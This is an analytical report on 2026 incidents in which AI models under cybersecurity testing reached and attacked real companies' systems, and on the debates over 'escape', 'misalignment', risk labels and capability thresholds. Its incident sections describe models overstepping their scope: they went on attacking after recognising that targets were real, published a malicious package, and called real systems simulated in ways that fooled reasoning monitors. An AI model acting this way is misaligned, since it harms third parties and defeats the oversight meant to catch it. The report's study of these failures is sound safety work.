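Anthropic's experiments offer some evidence on whether a clear statement of scope would help. Its researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run and inserted a message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. When the message came right before the model's next step, the model stopped in 90% of the replays. With three steps in between, it stopped in 40%, and without the message it never stopped.

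These replays started near points where the model took harmful actions, so they can't establish what a clear prompt at the beginning would have done. It might have worked better, since the model would not yet have committed to a plan. But the original run lasted more than 1,800 actions, and if a reminder loses half its effect in three steps, an instruction at the start could well have faded too.

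### Escapes and open doors

Journalists described several of these events as escapes. Alspach (2026), in *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*, wrote that the models "managed to escape" and attributed this to Anthropic, although Anthropic had written that Claude did not deliberately try to escape in any of the incidents. CyberScoop's headline, *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*, also calls them escapes. Axios corrected *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* and added a note that, according to Anthropic, the models had not escaped.

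A sandbox is a closed environment for running software that might do harm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) defines a sandbox escape as a model exploiting a flaw in the sandbox to reach systems it should be walled off from. By that definition, only one of the four cases below was an escape.

| Case | Internet access the testers intended | How the models got out | Sandbox escape? |
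|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own test (Hugging Face) | No direct access | They exploited an unknown flaw | Yes |
| Irregular's tests | None | Someone had left the connection open | No |
| Frontier Security's test of Kimi K3 | A few permitted sites | GitHub was among the permitted sites | No |
| AISI's test | Open access | AISI had let them out | No |

The two cases need different fixes. A stronger sandbox would have helped OpenAI but not AISI, whose sandbox worked as designed. AISI needed limits on what its agents could do online and someone to monitor them in real time.

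The line is less sharp than the table suggests. Mythos 5 got online with login details it found during the exercise. Anthropic described this in July as an "open path", and in September wrote that the model had "quickly exited its intended environment". Finding and using login details is part of a capture-the-flag exercise, so it is reasonable not to call this an escape. But a reader who takes "escape" to mean leaving the place where the testers wanted the model to stay would say that Mythos 5 escaped.

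Calling the incident an "escape" also puts the blame on the model, while "misconfiguration" puts it on the evaluator. A developer therefore has some reason to prefer "misconfiguration", although the wording made no difference to the company whose database Claude had entered.

### One issue or several incidents

In its August post, Irregular wrote that its customers' disclosures all concerned "the same underlying issue" and were "not materially separate incidents". By then, Anthropic had described three incidents, and OpenAI and Meta had described one each.

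Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". He is right, just as one faulty batch of brakes can cause five separate crashes. He also objected that Irregular had linked internet access to many different incidents at multiple organisations, and said both statements could not be true. This was less fair, because both could be true if the second covered events outside Irregular's tests, such as AISI's.

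Counting several events as one is not unusual. OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026) combines the cases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in one entry, and the AI Incident Database (2026) has a single entry for Anthropic's cases. AISI also treats its 19 unsanctioned actions as one incident, but it published the number of actions and runs, so readers can recount using a different unit. Irregular gave no total and wrote of "a handful" of cases.

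The word "issue" causes more confusion than "incident" because it could mean either the coincidence of names or the open connection. Irregular traced the issue to "a single evaluation scenario", which fits the coincidence of names. But Anthropic wrote that each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario, and it reported a matching name in only one of them. All three involved an open connection, so that problem was not confined to one scenario. A reader would have to confuse the two meanings to conclude that Irregular solved the whole problem by disabling one exercise.

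This ambiguity matters whether or not the law requires anyone to report such events, because the number of events counted affects how far people look for more. On 7 August, Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that the company had declined to tell him whether other clients were affected. It said there were "no current open issues", but would not clarify whether "issues" meant faulty settings or undisclosed break-ins. The company wrote that it had timed its own post, published later that month, to follow public comments from "all relevant customers".

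Google was not among the customers who had spoken. It confirmed only in September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May. Irregular then said, as Constantin reported, that this was the same issue and that it had told the relevant developers in late July. A definition of "incident" would not have revealed Google's involvement to the public. Irregular knew about it and did not disclose it, though it may have been bound by confidentiality, so this part of the story is closer to concealment than to terminology drift.

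### Did the wording cause the break-ins?

The public record supports a technical explanation of the open connection much more strongly than a terminological one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Irregular all seem to have used "no internet access" to mean that the test machines could not reach the public internet. Under that definition, the claim that the machines had no internet access was clear but false.

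The number of customers also makes differing definitions a less likely cause, because several developers would each have had to misread Irregular. They might have done so if they all received the same badly worded document, but one fault in a shared environment is a simpler explanation. Lahav's remark about isolation controls also describes an omission and doesn't suggest that anyone misread a word.

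The case resembles Mars Climate Orbiter, where the specification gave the right unit but nobody tested whether the file matched it. A more precise phrase, such as "no route from any test machine to a public address", would have helped mainly by making it clear what to test, though it would not by itself have closed the connection.

Some doubt remains because a setting is misconfigured only if it differs from what someone intended. If one engineer had opened the connection for realism and a colleague had then told customers that the exercise was offline, that would also look like a misconfiguration afterwards. Irregular's statement that the access was unintentional counts against this possibility, but it is the company's own account, and Woodward complained that outsiders could not check anything in it. ComplexDiscovery notes that the contracts between the developers and the evaluator are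 not public. The most useful evidence would be any specification that Anthropic and Irregular agreed on and the history of changes to the network settings.

There is a better case for blaming the prompt's wording about scope. Anthropic thinks Claude probably would not have gone online at all if the prompt had made clear which systems were in and out of scope. When its researchers added clues that an attack was unauthorised, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. But Anthropic also believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the environments had been offline as intended. Nobody can be sure that a better prompt alone would have prevented them.

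AISI's case best supports an explanation based on terminology, because the connection was working as planned and the testers had never specified what "internet access" was for. Even so, the institute has not relied on rewording its prompts.

### New rules for evaluators

At the end of August, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

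- By default, the test environment has no internet access, and its only outside connection is to the model. The evaluator verifies this before every evaluation.
- Before the real runs, the evaluator has the model try to break out of the sandbox under close supervision.
- The evaluator confirms that the exercise has a solution, because models that cannot complete a task often look for a way around it.
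- Every prompt states the targets, permitted actions and network limits.
- A monitor that has been given the scope watches each run, and alerts a person and ends the run if the model goes outside it.

Under the fourth practice, evaluators should write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The instruction still makes sense if the model finds an open connection. If an exercise needs the internet, Anthropic and the evaluator will work out whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that leaves its scope.

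Most of these practices concern checking and monitoring, and only one is mainly about terminology, which seems right given how the break-ins happened. Anthropic has resumed outside cybersecurity tests under the new rules and says it also follows them internally.

Other organisations have made similar changes. AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests. It resumed most testing around the start of October, after tightening its internet controls and adding real-time monitoring, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It now expects staff to justify internet access for each test. OpenAI promised to review how it agrees on scope, isolation and internet access with outside testers. Semafor reported in August that Irregular had cut off internet access entirely until it has a new process for containing models.

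In November the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cybersecurity agency, published guidance on such tests, *Securing AI testing environments*. The guidance warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards, and it defines an "AI testing harness" as the controls, tools, monitoring, workflows and supporting infrastructure that testers use to manage a model. Anthropic had described its July incidents as closer to a "harness and operational failure" than to a failure of the model. Under the Australian definition, the harness would include the network controls and the monitoring. An engineer who uses "harness" to mean only the program that passes text and commands to and from the model would wrongly look for the fault in that program.

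Irregular promised a white paper on how to run these tests safely, including standards for internet access, but had announced no publication date by early November. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate Anthropic's four incidents. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and gives METR access to transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information.

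METR does not appear to have published any findings on the incidents by early December. In August, METR (2026) reported that a first scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of a report that Anthropic had written in August, using only that report. The full investigation could go further, because METR can ask Anthropic's staff what they had agreed with Irregular before the tests and what the "misunderstanding" was.

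## "Safety", "alignment" and "misalignment" in AI risk reports

In July 2026 Anthropic described the break-ins by its Claude models as mostly an operational failure, and in September it called the models' behaviour misaligned. To tell whether the company had changed its view of the facts or its use of the word, readers need to know what "misaligned" means. AI developers, reviewers and critics don't agree on that, and they don't fully agree on what "safe" means either.

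### What people mean by a safe model

ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide for writers of technical standards, defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. *The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) explains that risk here combines the probability of harm with its severity, and that society's current values determine what is tolerable. In AI, "safety" has at least three other common uses.

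| What "safe" means | Typical evidence | Harm the evidence can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The risk of harm is tolerable | An analysis of hazards in a stated use | Hazards that nobody thought of |
| The model does what its developer intends | Tests of whether it follows its instructions and principles | Harm that follows from the intention itself |
| The model refuses harmful requests | The share of harmful requests it refuses | Harm it does while carrying out a permitted request |
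| The model resists attack | Attempts to get round its safeguards | Harm that involves no attacker |

The summer's break-ins belong in the third row. Anthropic noted in July that the models had received their usual "safety training", although other safeguards were off. That training mostly teaches a model which requests to refuse. But the testers wanted Claude to attempt the capture-the-flag exercises, so there was no request it should have refused, and the danger came from how it carried them out.

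### Khlaaf on requirements and safety

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023), a paper for the security company Trail of Bits, criticises the usage in the second row of the table. Khlaaf starts from the distinction engineers already make between requirements and safety. A system requirement states what a system should do to satisfy the people it serves, while safety concerns the harm the system may do to its surroundings, even when it meets its requirements perfectly. "Value alignment" means that an AI system's goals and behaviour match human values. Khlaaf classes it as a kind of requirement because values are among the things people want a system to satisfy, so evidence that a model is aligned doesn't establish that it is safe.

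Khlaaf illustrates this with a self-driving car. The car is required to get into the correct lane before a turn, but it could do this every time by cutting in front of other drivers. So engineers derive a separate safety requirement that the car must not change lanes if doing so would force another road user to brake, accelerate or corner at more than two metres per second squared. A log of 1,000 correct lane choices would support the first requirement but not the second, because it doesn't record what the other drivers had to do.

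A developer's intentions can include avoiding harm. Anthropic, for instance, trains Claude on a "constitution", a document that sets out how the model should behave and covers much more than being useful to customers. Khlaaf anticipates this point and argues that the developer still needs a risk assessment, because even a well-meant specification can have harmful effects that nobody foresaw.

That answer is convincing, but Khlaaf also says that alignment should not count as a subset of safety, which seems too strong. In the car example, the limit on other drivers' braking is a safety requirement that the car's makers also intend the car to respect. If a developer intends its model to stay out of strangers' computers and the model breaks into them anyway, its failure to do what was intended is itself the hazard. In such cases, alignment is evidence about safety, though not enough on its own.

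### Singhal on safety and security

Singhal makes a different complaint, that what developers call safety in their safety frameworks is really security. The two differ in three ways on this account:

- Safety depends on the risk that society will tolerate, and security on a policy that the system's owner writes.
- Safety belongs to the whole system, including the people who use it, whereas security guards a boundary, often around one component.
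- Work on safety can stop, at least for a while, once the remaining risk is tolerable. Security against an adversary who adapts has no such natural end.

Under the frameworks, developers set the thresholds, test mainly the model, and judge for themselves whether the safeguards are good enough. Singhal concludes that a developer can fully follow its framework while the wider system remains unsafe. Similarly, locking a gun in a safe secures that gun, but a society's safety from guns depends on its laws, training and norms. Singhal accepts that restricting a model's access to dangerous tools can lower the risk in practice.

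Khlaaf and Singhal both want AI developers to use established terms properly, but they define security differently. Khlaaf defines security as protecting a system from hostile outsiders, and safety as protecting the outside world from the system. By these definitions, a test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon would be mainly about safety, because the harm is to the outside world. Singhal counts the same test as security because the developer sets the limit. The claim that the frameworks describe security is therefore largely true by Singhal's definition but largely false by Khlaaf's.

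Singhal acknowledges that the contrasts are analytical and not fixed borders between fields, but someone who reads only the conclusion may think the frameworks ignore harm to the public. Stated without the disputed word, the complaint is that developers decide how much risk everyone else has to bear. That objection is serious, but calling the frameworks "security" doesn't strengthen it.

In 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and, Singhal notes, turned its focus to national security and crime. The abbreviation stayed the same, so older uses of "AISI" refer to a body with a different remit.

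### Whether AI needs its own terms

People who work on AI can reasonably answer that their field is young and needs its own vocabulary. A safety case traditionally covers a stated use in a stated setting, but a general-purpose model has no single use. Khlaaf agrees that this makes the risk of such models intractable to evaluate, and proposes that developers define the conditions under which each system should operate.

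The older terms also don't cover every problem. Engineers say that a system has failed when it can no longer perform a required function. Claude was persistently performing its function when it broke into real companies, so "failure" doesn't describe what went wrong. Khlaaf also points out that "fault", "error" and "failure" have no consistent meaning across the older fields' standards.

This is a good argument for inventing new words, but a weaker one for giving old words new meanings. An aviation regulator who sees "misalignment" for the first time will probably ask what it means, but may assume that "safe" has its familiar meaning. Shaw and Gaines called this situation conflict.

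A new word also loses this advantage once people get used to it. The dissertation *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents* uses "misalignment" for agents that pursue goals different from what their operators intended, while Anthropic's definition is not about goals.

### Anthropic's definition of misalignment

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, devotes a section to definitions. Anthropic calls misalignment "a latent property of a specific computation" that a model performs in a given context. The computation is misaligned if it meets two conditions:

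1. A reasonable person who fully understood the situation would consider it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution.
2. It influences the model's output, or plausibly could.

"Latent" means that the misalignment doesn't have to be visible to anyone. If a model schemes within a single forward pass (the calculation that produces the next piece of text), the computation is misaligned even if the text looks harmless. To recognize this, the reasonable person may need tools for reading a model's internal workings that don't exist yet.

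Anthropic then divides misalignment into types. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, paraphrases the main ones roughly as follows.

| Type | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Coherent | The model is working towards some goal or set of preferences that its developer would reject |
| Pervasive | It occurs across a broad range of inputs, so training or testing should reveal it |
| Context-dependent | It occurs in conditions narrow enough for training and testing to miss |
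| Severe | It could contribute to one of the routes to catastrophe that Anthropic treats as priorities |

There are eight priority routes, which include undermining safety research, planting hidden weaknesses in code and copying the model to computers outside Anthropic's control.

These definitions matter because Anthropic calculates this risk, in principle, by adding up the expected catastrophic harm from misaligned computations that nobody prevents. The total therefore excludes any harm that falls outside the definition of "misalignment".

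Mowshowitz likes the definition, calls the whole set "solid first attempts", and suggests some changes. One is to replace "constitution" with a more general phrase so that other developers can use the definition. Another is to require that the reasonable person finds the computation unjustified after reflection, since breaking a rule is sometimes right.

Mowshowitz's objection to "context-dependent" is more serious. The narrow context could be that the model is confident nobody is testing it, or that it has a lot to gain. Misalignment of that kind would be especially dangerous, although "context-dependent" sounds milder than "pervasive". He also worries that tying "severe" to a list of priority routes encourages people to treat those routes as the only ones that matter.

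### A careless agent

Suppose someone asks an AI agent to free up disk space, and it deletes the only copy of a clinic's patient records. Whether this was misalignment depends on what happened before the deletion.

If nothing indicated that the files were important, the agent made an honest mistake, which Anthropic's definition leaves out. If the agent read a label saying "only copy", convinced itself that there must be another one and went ahead, a reasonable person would probably object to that reasoning, so it would count.

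The definition is hard to apply to an agent that never looked at the label. It covers computations that the model performs, but carelessness often consists of not performing one. An inspector with perfect tools might find nothing objectionable in any step, only a missing check. The phrase "fully understood the situation" leaves this case unresolved, because someone who knew about the clinic would certainly object to the deletion but might not object to the agent's reasoning given what it had seen.

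Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI risk, has raised a higher-stakes version of this problem. As Mowshowitz reports it, an AI that is not misaligned could still produce a misaligned one by being sloppy when it launches other agents or trains a new model. Under Anthropic's approach, the first AI's sloppiness is a failure of competence, and only the resulting AI is misaligned.

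Risk reports can separate misalignment from careless mistakes, as long as somebody accounts for both. But according to Mowshowitz, the misalignment part of Anthropic's analysis explicitly excludes sloppy code and honest mistakes. The other two parts cover automated AI research and biological and chemical weapons, and neither is mainly about careless agents. Mowshowitz thinks the problems at OpenAI before its models broke into Hugging Face were mostly incidental harm of this kind, including accidental damage to a training pipeline, and would call it misalignment in a high-stakes setting.

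Someone could easily read "the risk from misalignment is low" as "the risk from AI agents acting on their own is low". The second claim follows from the first only if careless agents can't cause a catastrophe. This is plausible for an agent that cleans up disks, but much less so for one that helps train its successor.

### From "operational failure" to "misaligned"

In its July post, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It thought the models' mistake about their surroundings was arguably reasonable, and it saw no evidence of "a model pursuing a goal of its own". But it acknowledged that the lengths Claude Mythos 5 went to to publish a malicious software package fell short of ideal behaviour, whatever the model believed.

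On 31 August, Anthropic attributed the incidents to a failure of operational security and two alignment issues: "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Nine days later it called these issues "biased reasoning" and "recklessness", and described both as forms of misalignment. "Biased" is more cautious, because "motivated" suggests that the model wanted to reach a particular conclusion. It also fits the evidence better, since Anthropic found no sign that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being dishonest.

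Much of the September evidence was new. Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions one at a time and asked whether each came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly said this about only 1% of them. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the copies had to answer the question, whereas the original model often didn't address it. But in 72% of cases the original model described the results as part of the simulation.

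The researchers also replayed the moment just before Mythos 5 committed to uploading the package, adding signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. It stopped uploading the package by the original route only when told outright that the target was a live computer on the public internet. If its behaviour had been driven mainly by a belief that it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have had more effect.

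In July, Anthropic praised an internal research model for stopping an attack once it had identified its target as real. But the same model kept attacking in most replays, so the original result may have been luck.

But some of the most damaging facts were already in the July post. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company's systems, and this never made it stop. Applying each sense of "misalignment" to what Anthropic knew at each date can separate the effect of the evidence from the effect of the definition.

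| Sense of "misalignment" | What Anthropic knew in July | What it knew in September |
|---|---|---|
| The model pursues a goal of its own | Not misaligned | Not misaligned |
| The August definition | Opus 4.7 probably misaligned, Mythos 5 unclear | Both misaligned |

The first row doesn't change because in September Anthropic still found no goals beyond the assigned task. So the broader meaning of the word probably explains most of the change for Opus 4.7. The new evidence mattered more for Mythos 5, because in July it still seemed possible that the model had sincerely misunderstood where it was.

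Anthropic attributes the revision to the evidence. It may not have consciously changed its definition, since the July post didn't give one. The two accounts can also both be true, because "operational failure" explains how the models could reach real systems and "misaligned" describes what they did there. The phrase "closer to" made them sound like alternatives.

AISI's tests help to separate them, because their internet connection was open on purpose. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%), which a misconfigured network can't explain.

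The distinction between misaligned goals and misaligned behaviour has already caused trouble outside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, quotes the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin's criticism of a letter from Anthropic to Congress. According to Calvin, the letter blamed the incidents on the misconfiguration and said they were not "evidence of misaligned goals", and Anthropic later walked this back. Taken literally, the letter's statement agrees with the September findings, since the models had no goals beyond their task. But a member of Congress would probably have taken it to mean that the models were not misaligned. Mowshowitz reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepted that the company could have handled the letter better.

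The description also affects what needs fixing. If the only problem was an open connection, closing it would be enough. After judging the behaviour misaligned, Anthropic also added a pre-release test in which the exercise has no solution within its scope. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the newer models acted only after stating, correctly, that they were in a simulation.

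### What "low" risk means

Anthropic sums up its risk assessments in a word or two. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded for the company that there was "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of its models acting on their own in ways that substantially contribute to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation of this vague rating, which relies on another vague word: the models "do not pose a significant risk" of actions that "contribute significantly" to catastrophic outcomes.

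In April 2026, Anthropic again rated the risk as very low but said it was higher than before. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company raised the rating to "low" in August, citing the cybersecurity incidents. Anyone who followed only the labels would have seen no change in April and a jump in August.

The meaning of the step up to "low" is also unclear. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic argued that its claims implied a very low risk from the eight routes, but chose "low" because it had become less certain. The label therefore reflects both the estimated risk and Anthropic's uncertainty about that estimate. Mowshowitz also notes that the total could not have been "very low", because Anthropic rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low", and a sum of risks can't be smaller than one of its parts.

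The name of the risk also changed, from "sabotage" in the February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) to "misalignment in high-stakes settings" in the August edition. The later assessment also covered more capable models. A rise from "very low" to "low" could reflect any of these changes, and readers can't tell from the wording alone how much each contributed.

Research on words for probability gives good reason to expect misunderstandings. Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's office for intelligence estimates, recalled in a 1964 essay that his board had once written an estimate together and all agreed to call a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When he asked the members what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

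Publishing a definition does not ensure that readers interpret a term as intended. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate science for governments, defines "very unlikely" as a probability of at most 10%. In 2009 the psychologists David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por reported an experiment in which volunteers read sentences from the panel's reports and tended to interpret phrases such as "very unlikely" as less extreme than the panel intended, even when they could consult its definitions. Putting the numbers next to the words in each sentence reduced the problem.

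Those studies concern only probability. "Low risk" is harder to interpret because risk also depends on how bad the outcome would be. "Low" could also mean low in absolute terms or low compared with the risk other developers' models already pose, and Anthropic discusses both.

Small differences in interpretation can grow when an argument combines several words for probability. Anthropic claims that unknown severe pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely", and that if it exists, the catastrophic harm is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. Suppose one reader takes these to mean 1% and 75%. The chance of misalignment with unmitigated harm is then 1% × 25%, or 0.25%. Another reader takes them to mean 10% and 60%, and gets 10% × 40%, or 4%. Both readings are reasonable, but the second gives a risk 16 times as high.

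Anthropic could fairly object that it has no data from which to calculate such probabilities, so numbers would look more precise than they are. A range such as "between 0.1% and 5%" would meet most of that objection, because it is plainly a rough judgement but still specific enough for other people to disagree with.

### METR's reviews

METR has reviewed several of these assessments. Its March 2026 *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in places.

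In its May review of the February assessment of automated research, METR (2026) judged the rating separately from the argument for it. METR would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating if it had considered only Anthropic's written evidence, but it agreed after considering other evidence. Someone who heard only that METR agreed with the rating might think that it had also endorsed the argument. For a risk report to work as a safety case, its argument has to hold up without evidence that only the reviewers know about.

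The October review of the misalignment section, by Jurkovic and colleagues, was a lighter check. Anthropic could veto publication, but it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions. In Mowshowitz's summary, the reviewers questioned the method but affirmed that the risk is low.

One of Anthropic's September findings gives a reason to question the method. The August argument relies partly on monitoring to catch models before they do serious harm. Anthropic later tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model had described its surroundings as simulated and the monitors accepted the description. Mowshowitz makes a similar point about the original incidents, which Anthropic discovered only after OpenAI's disclosure, but overstates it by treating every run in Anthropic's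 first search as if it had open internet access.

METR had much more access for its November review of the section on automated research, including a private version of the risk report and other unpublished data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. This is reassuring, but the members of Kent's board also agreed on a phrase, and they meant different probabilities by it. Unless METR and Anthropic both say roughly what probability they mean by "low", nobody can tell how closely they agree.

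METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. A model can cross that threshold and still be rated low risk, because the threshold concerns what models can do and the rating concerns the harm that Anthropic expects. But the disagreement about the threshold may matter more in practice than the agreement about risk, since safeguards depend on such thresholds.

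## Risk tiers and capability thresholds in AI developers' frameworks

METR and Anthropic could at least argue about the same threshold, because both were reading Anthropic's policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, reports that twelve companies had safety frameworks by early 2026. Each company chooses its own capability thresholds, the levels of model ability at which it promises stronger safeguards. Several call them "high" or "critical", which makes them look like steps on a common scale.

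### What "high" and "critical" refer to

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability tiers, High and Critical. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that a High capability could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm", while a Critical one could "introduce unprecedented new pathways" to such harm. OpenAI will not deploy a model with High capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risk, and one with Critical capability needs safeguards even during development.

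Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines "Critical Capability Levels" as those at which a model could pose severe risk without additional mitigations. Google DeepMind (2025), the company's AI laboratory, reserves the word "critical" for threats that need the most rigorous governance. In April 2026 it added "Tracked Capability Levels" in some domains, presumably for capabilities that deserve attention but are not critical.

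Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, also from April 2026, bases its thresholds on whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a scenario that could end in catastrophe. "Critical" here describes the model's part in an attack. The earlier version, the *Frontier AI Framework*, used the phrase "uniquely enable". The new wording should be easier to meet, since a model can contribute substantially to an attack that other tools would also have made possible. But the consequence of meeting it is less definite. Meta used to promise that it would "stop development" if it could not mitigate a critical risk, whereas the corresponding sentence now refers only to a table of measures.

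Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes each capability in words and doesn't rank it. Earlier versions relied on "AI Safety Levels" (ASLs), a term whose meaning drifted. In 2023 it could refer to a class of models or to a set of safeguards. From October 2024 it meant only the safeguards, and since February 2026 Anthropic has used it only for safeguards on existing models.

| Developer | What the threshold depends on | Compared with what | Do safeguards count? |
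|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Whether the model strengthens known routes to severe harm or opens new ones | Tools available in 2021, for biological weapons | Not for the tier, but they do for the decision to release |
| Google | Whether the model could pose severe risk | Harm that would happen without the model | No |
| Meta | How much the model contributes to a catastrophic scenario | The definition names no baseline | The required measures depend on whether Meta can mitigate the risk |
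| Anthropic | What the model can do | The best AI of 2023, for novel weapons | Not for the threshold, but they do in its risk reports |

The frameworks also cover different dangers. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its upcoming model Astra. This is a weaker claim than finding that Astra had them, though people reading a headline with the word "critical" could easily miss the difference. When OpenAI adopted its current tiers in 2025, it had not yet specified how it would respond to a Critical model, according to the blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*.

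Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, so the same finding about a Claude model would not cross one. Williams and Freund note that the policy never had a formal category for cyber operations, but that the February 2026 version removed even the references to them without explanation. Mowshowitz finds the omission odd. Anthropic says the policy is only one part of its approach to safety, so the lack of a threshold doesn't mean that it has no safeguards.

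### One test result under four frameworks

Suppose an evaluator recruits people with undergraduate degrees in biology and splits them into groups, each with a different kind of help. All the groups attempt a harmless laboratory exercise that specialists consider about as hard as making a known pathogen that could start a pandemic.

| Help available | Share who succeed |
|---|---|
| Web search without AI | 10% |
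| The best AI model already freely available | 25% |
| The new model, safeguards off | 30% |
| The new model, safeguards on | 12% |

OpenAI would probably rate the new model High. That tier covers models that give people with basic training meaningful help in making a known biological threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Web search without AI is a fair stand-in for those tools, so the relevant gain is 20 percentage points. Someone still has to decide whether 20 points is "meaningful". The model wouldn't be Critical on this evidence, because the pathogen is known and people did the work. To decide whether it could release the model, OpenAI would then look at the result with safeguards on, where the gain is two points.

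Anthropic's nearest threshold is for models that can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background "create/obtain and deploy" such weapons. The participants have that background, but the exercise covers only making the pathogen, so using it as evidence requires assuming that the model would also help with deployment, or that deployment is easy. The threshold also has no baseline year. If Anthropic compared the model with web search, it would probably conclude that the model had crossed the threshold. If Anthropic compared the model with what people can already download, the gain would be five points, and the answer would be less clear. Crossing the threshold would commit Anthropic to at least its ASL-3 protections, which include filters on the model's conversations and controls against theft.

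Anthropic has a separate threshold for novel weapons, which the model has not crossed. It concerns whether a model could replace one of the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic reworded the threshold in May 2026 to match the threat more closely, but Mowshowitz worries that it now leaves out other ways a model could help.

Google's definition depends partly on how often people attempt attacks, which the test doesn't measure. In the September 2025 version, a model reached the biological level if its help to people with low to medium resources added expected harm at a severe scale. Suppose a successful attack would kill a million people, someone makes a serious attempt once every ten years on average, and the model raises the chance of success by 20 percentage points. The model then adds 0.1 × 0.2 × 1,000,000, or 20,000, expected deaths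 a year. With one attempt every 1,000 years, it adds 200. The evaluator's result is the same in both cases, but Google might say the model reached the level only in the first.

Under Meta's framework, someone has to decide whether the exercise matches one of the company's threat scenarios and whether 20 points, or five, is a substantial contribution. If both are true, the model reaches the critical threshold, but the result with safeguards on suggests that Meta could mitigate the risk, so the measures for unmitigated risks might not apply. Under the older wording, the model would probably not have reached the critical threshold, because a model can't "uniquely enable" something that a freely available one does almost as well.

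The same result could plausibly make a model High at OpenAI and critical at Google and Meta, while at Anthropic it would cross a threshold that has no rank. Anyone who assumed "critical" was the same tier everywhere would conclude that Google's and Meta's models were more dangerous than OpenAI's.

### How Anthropic reworded its threshold for AI research

Anthropic has a threshold for models that speed up AI research, because rapid progress could bring on the other dangers before anyone is ready for them. It added the threshold in October 2024 and has rewritten it four times since.

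| Version | Wording, in brief | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1, March 2025 | Two levels: automating an entry-level researcher's work (AI R&D-4), and dramatically accelerating progress (AI R&D-5) | Separated two ideas and gave each its own safeguards |
| 3.0, February 2026 | One level: compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Moved the line up |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Doubling means twice the progress, not twice the researchers' productivity | Ruled out an easier reading |
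| 3.4, July 2026 | Progress must be double both the expected rate without much AI help and the fastest past rate | Ruled out another easier reading |

The change in version 3.0 was substantive. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross AI R&D-4, but added that confidently ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgements than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed AI R&D-4. Williams and Freund point out that the single new threshold matches how Anthropic had previously measured AI R&D-5. A model that could replace a junior researcher would have crossed AI R&D-4 but might be far from the new threshold.

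If a model crossed AI R&D-4, the old policy also required Anthropic to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risk to an acceptable level. In version 3.0, a "strong argument" of this kind became a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic's main reason for the change was that less careful developers would set the pace if it paused alone. Williams and Freund also report the argument that burdensome obligations had given the company an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold. They were unhappy about the update at first, but decided that being honest about such constraints was better than keeping commitments the company would not follow.

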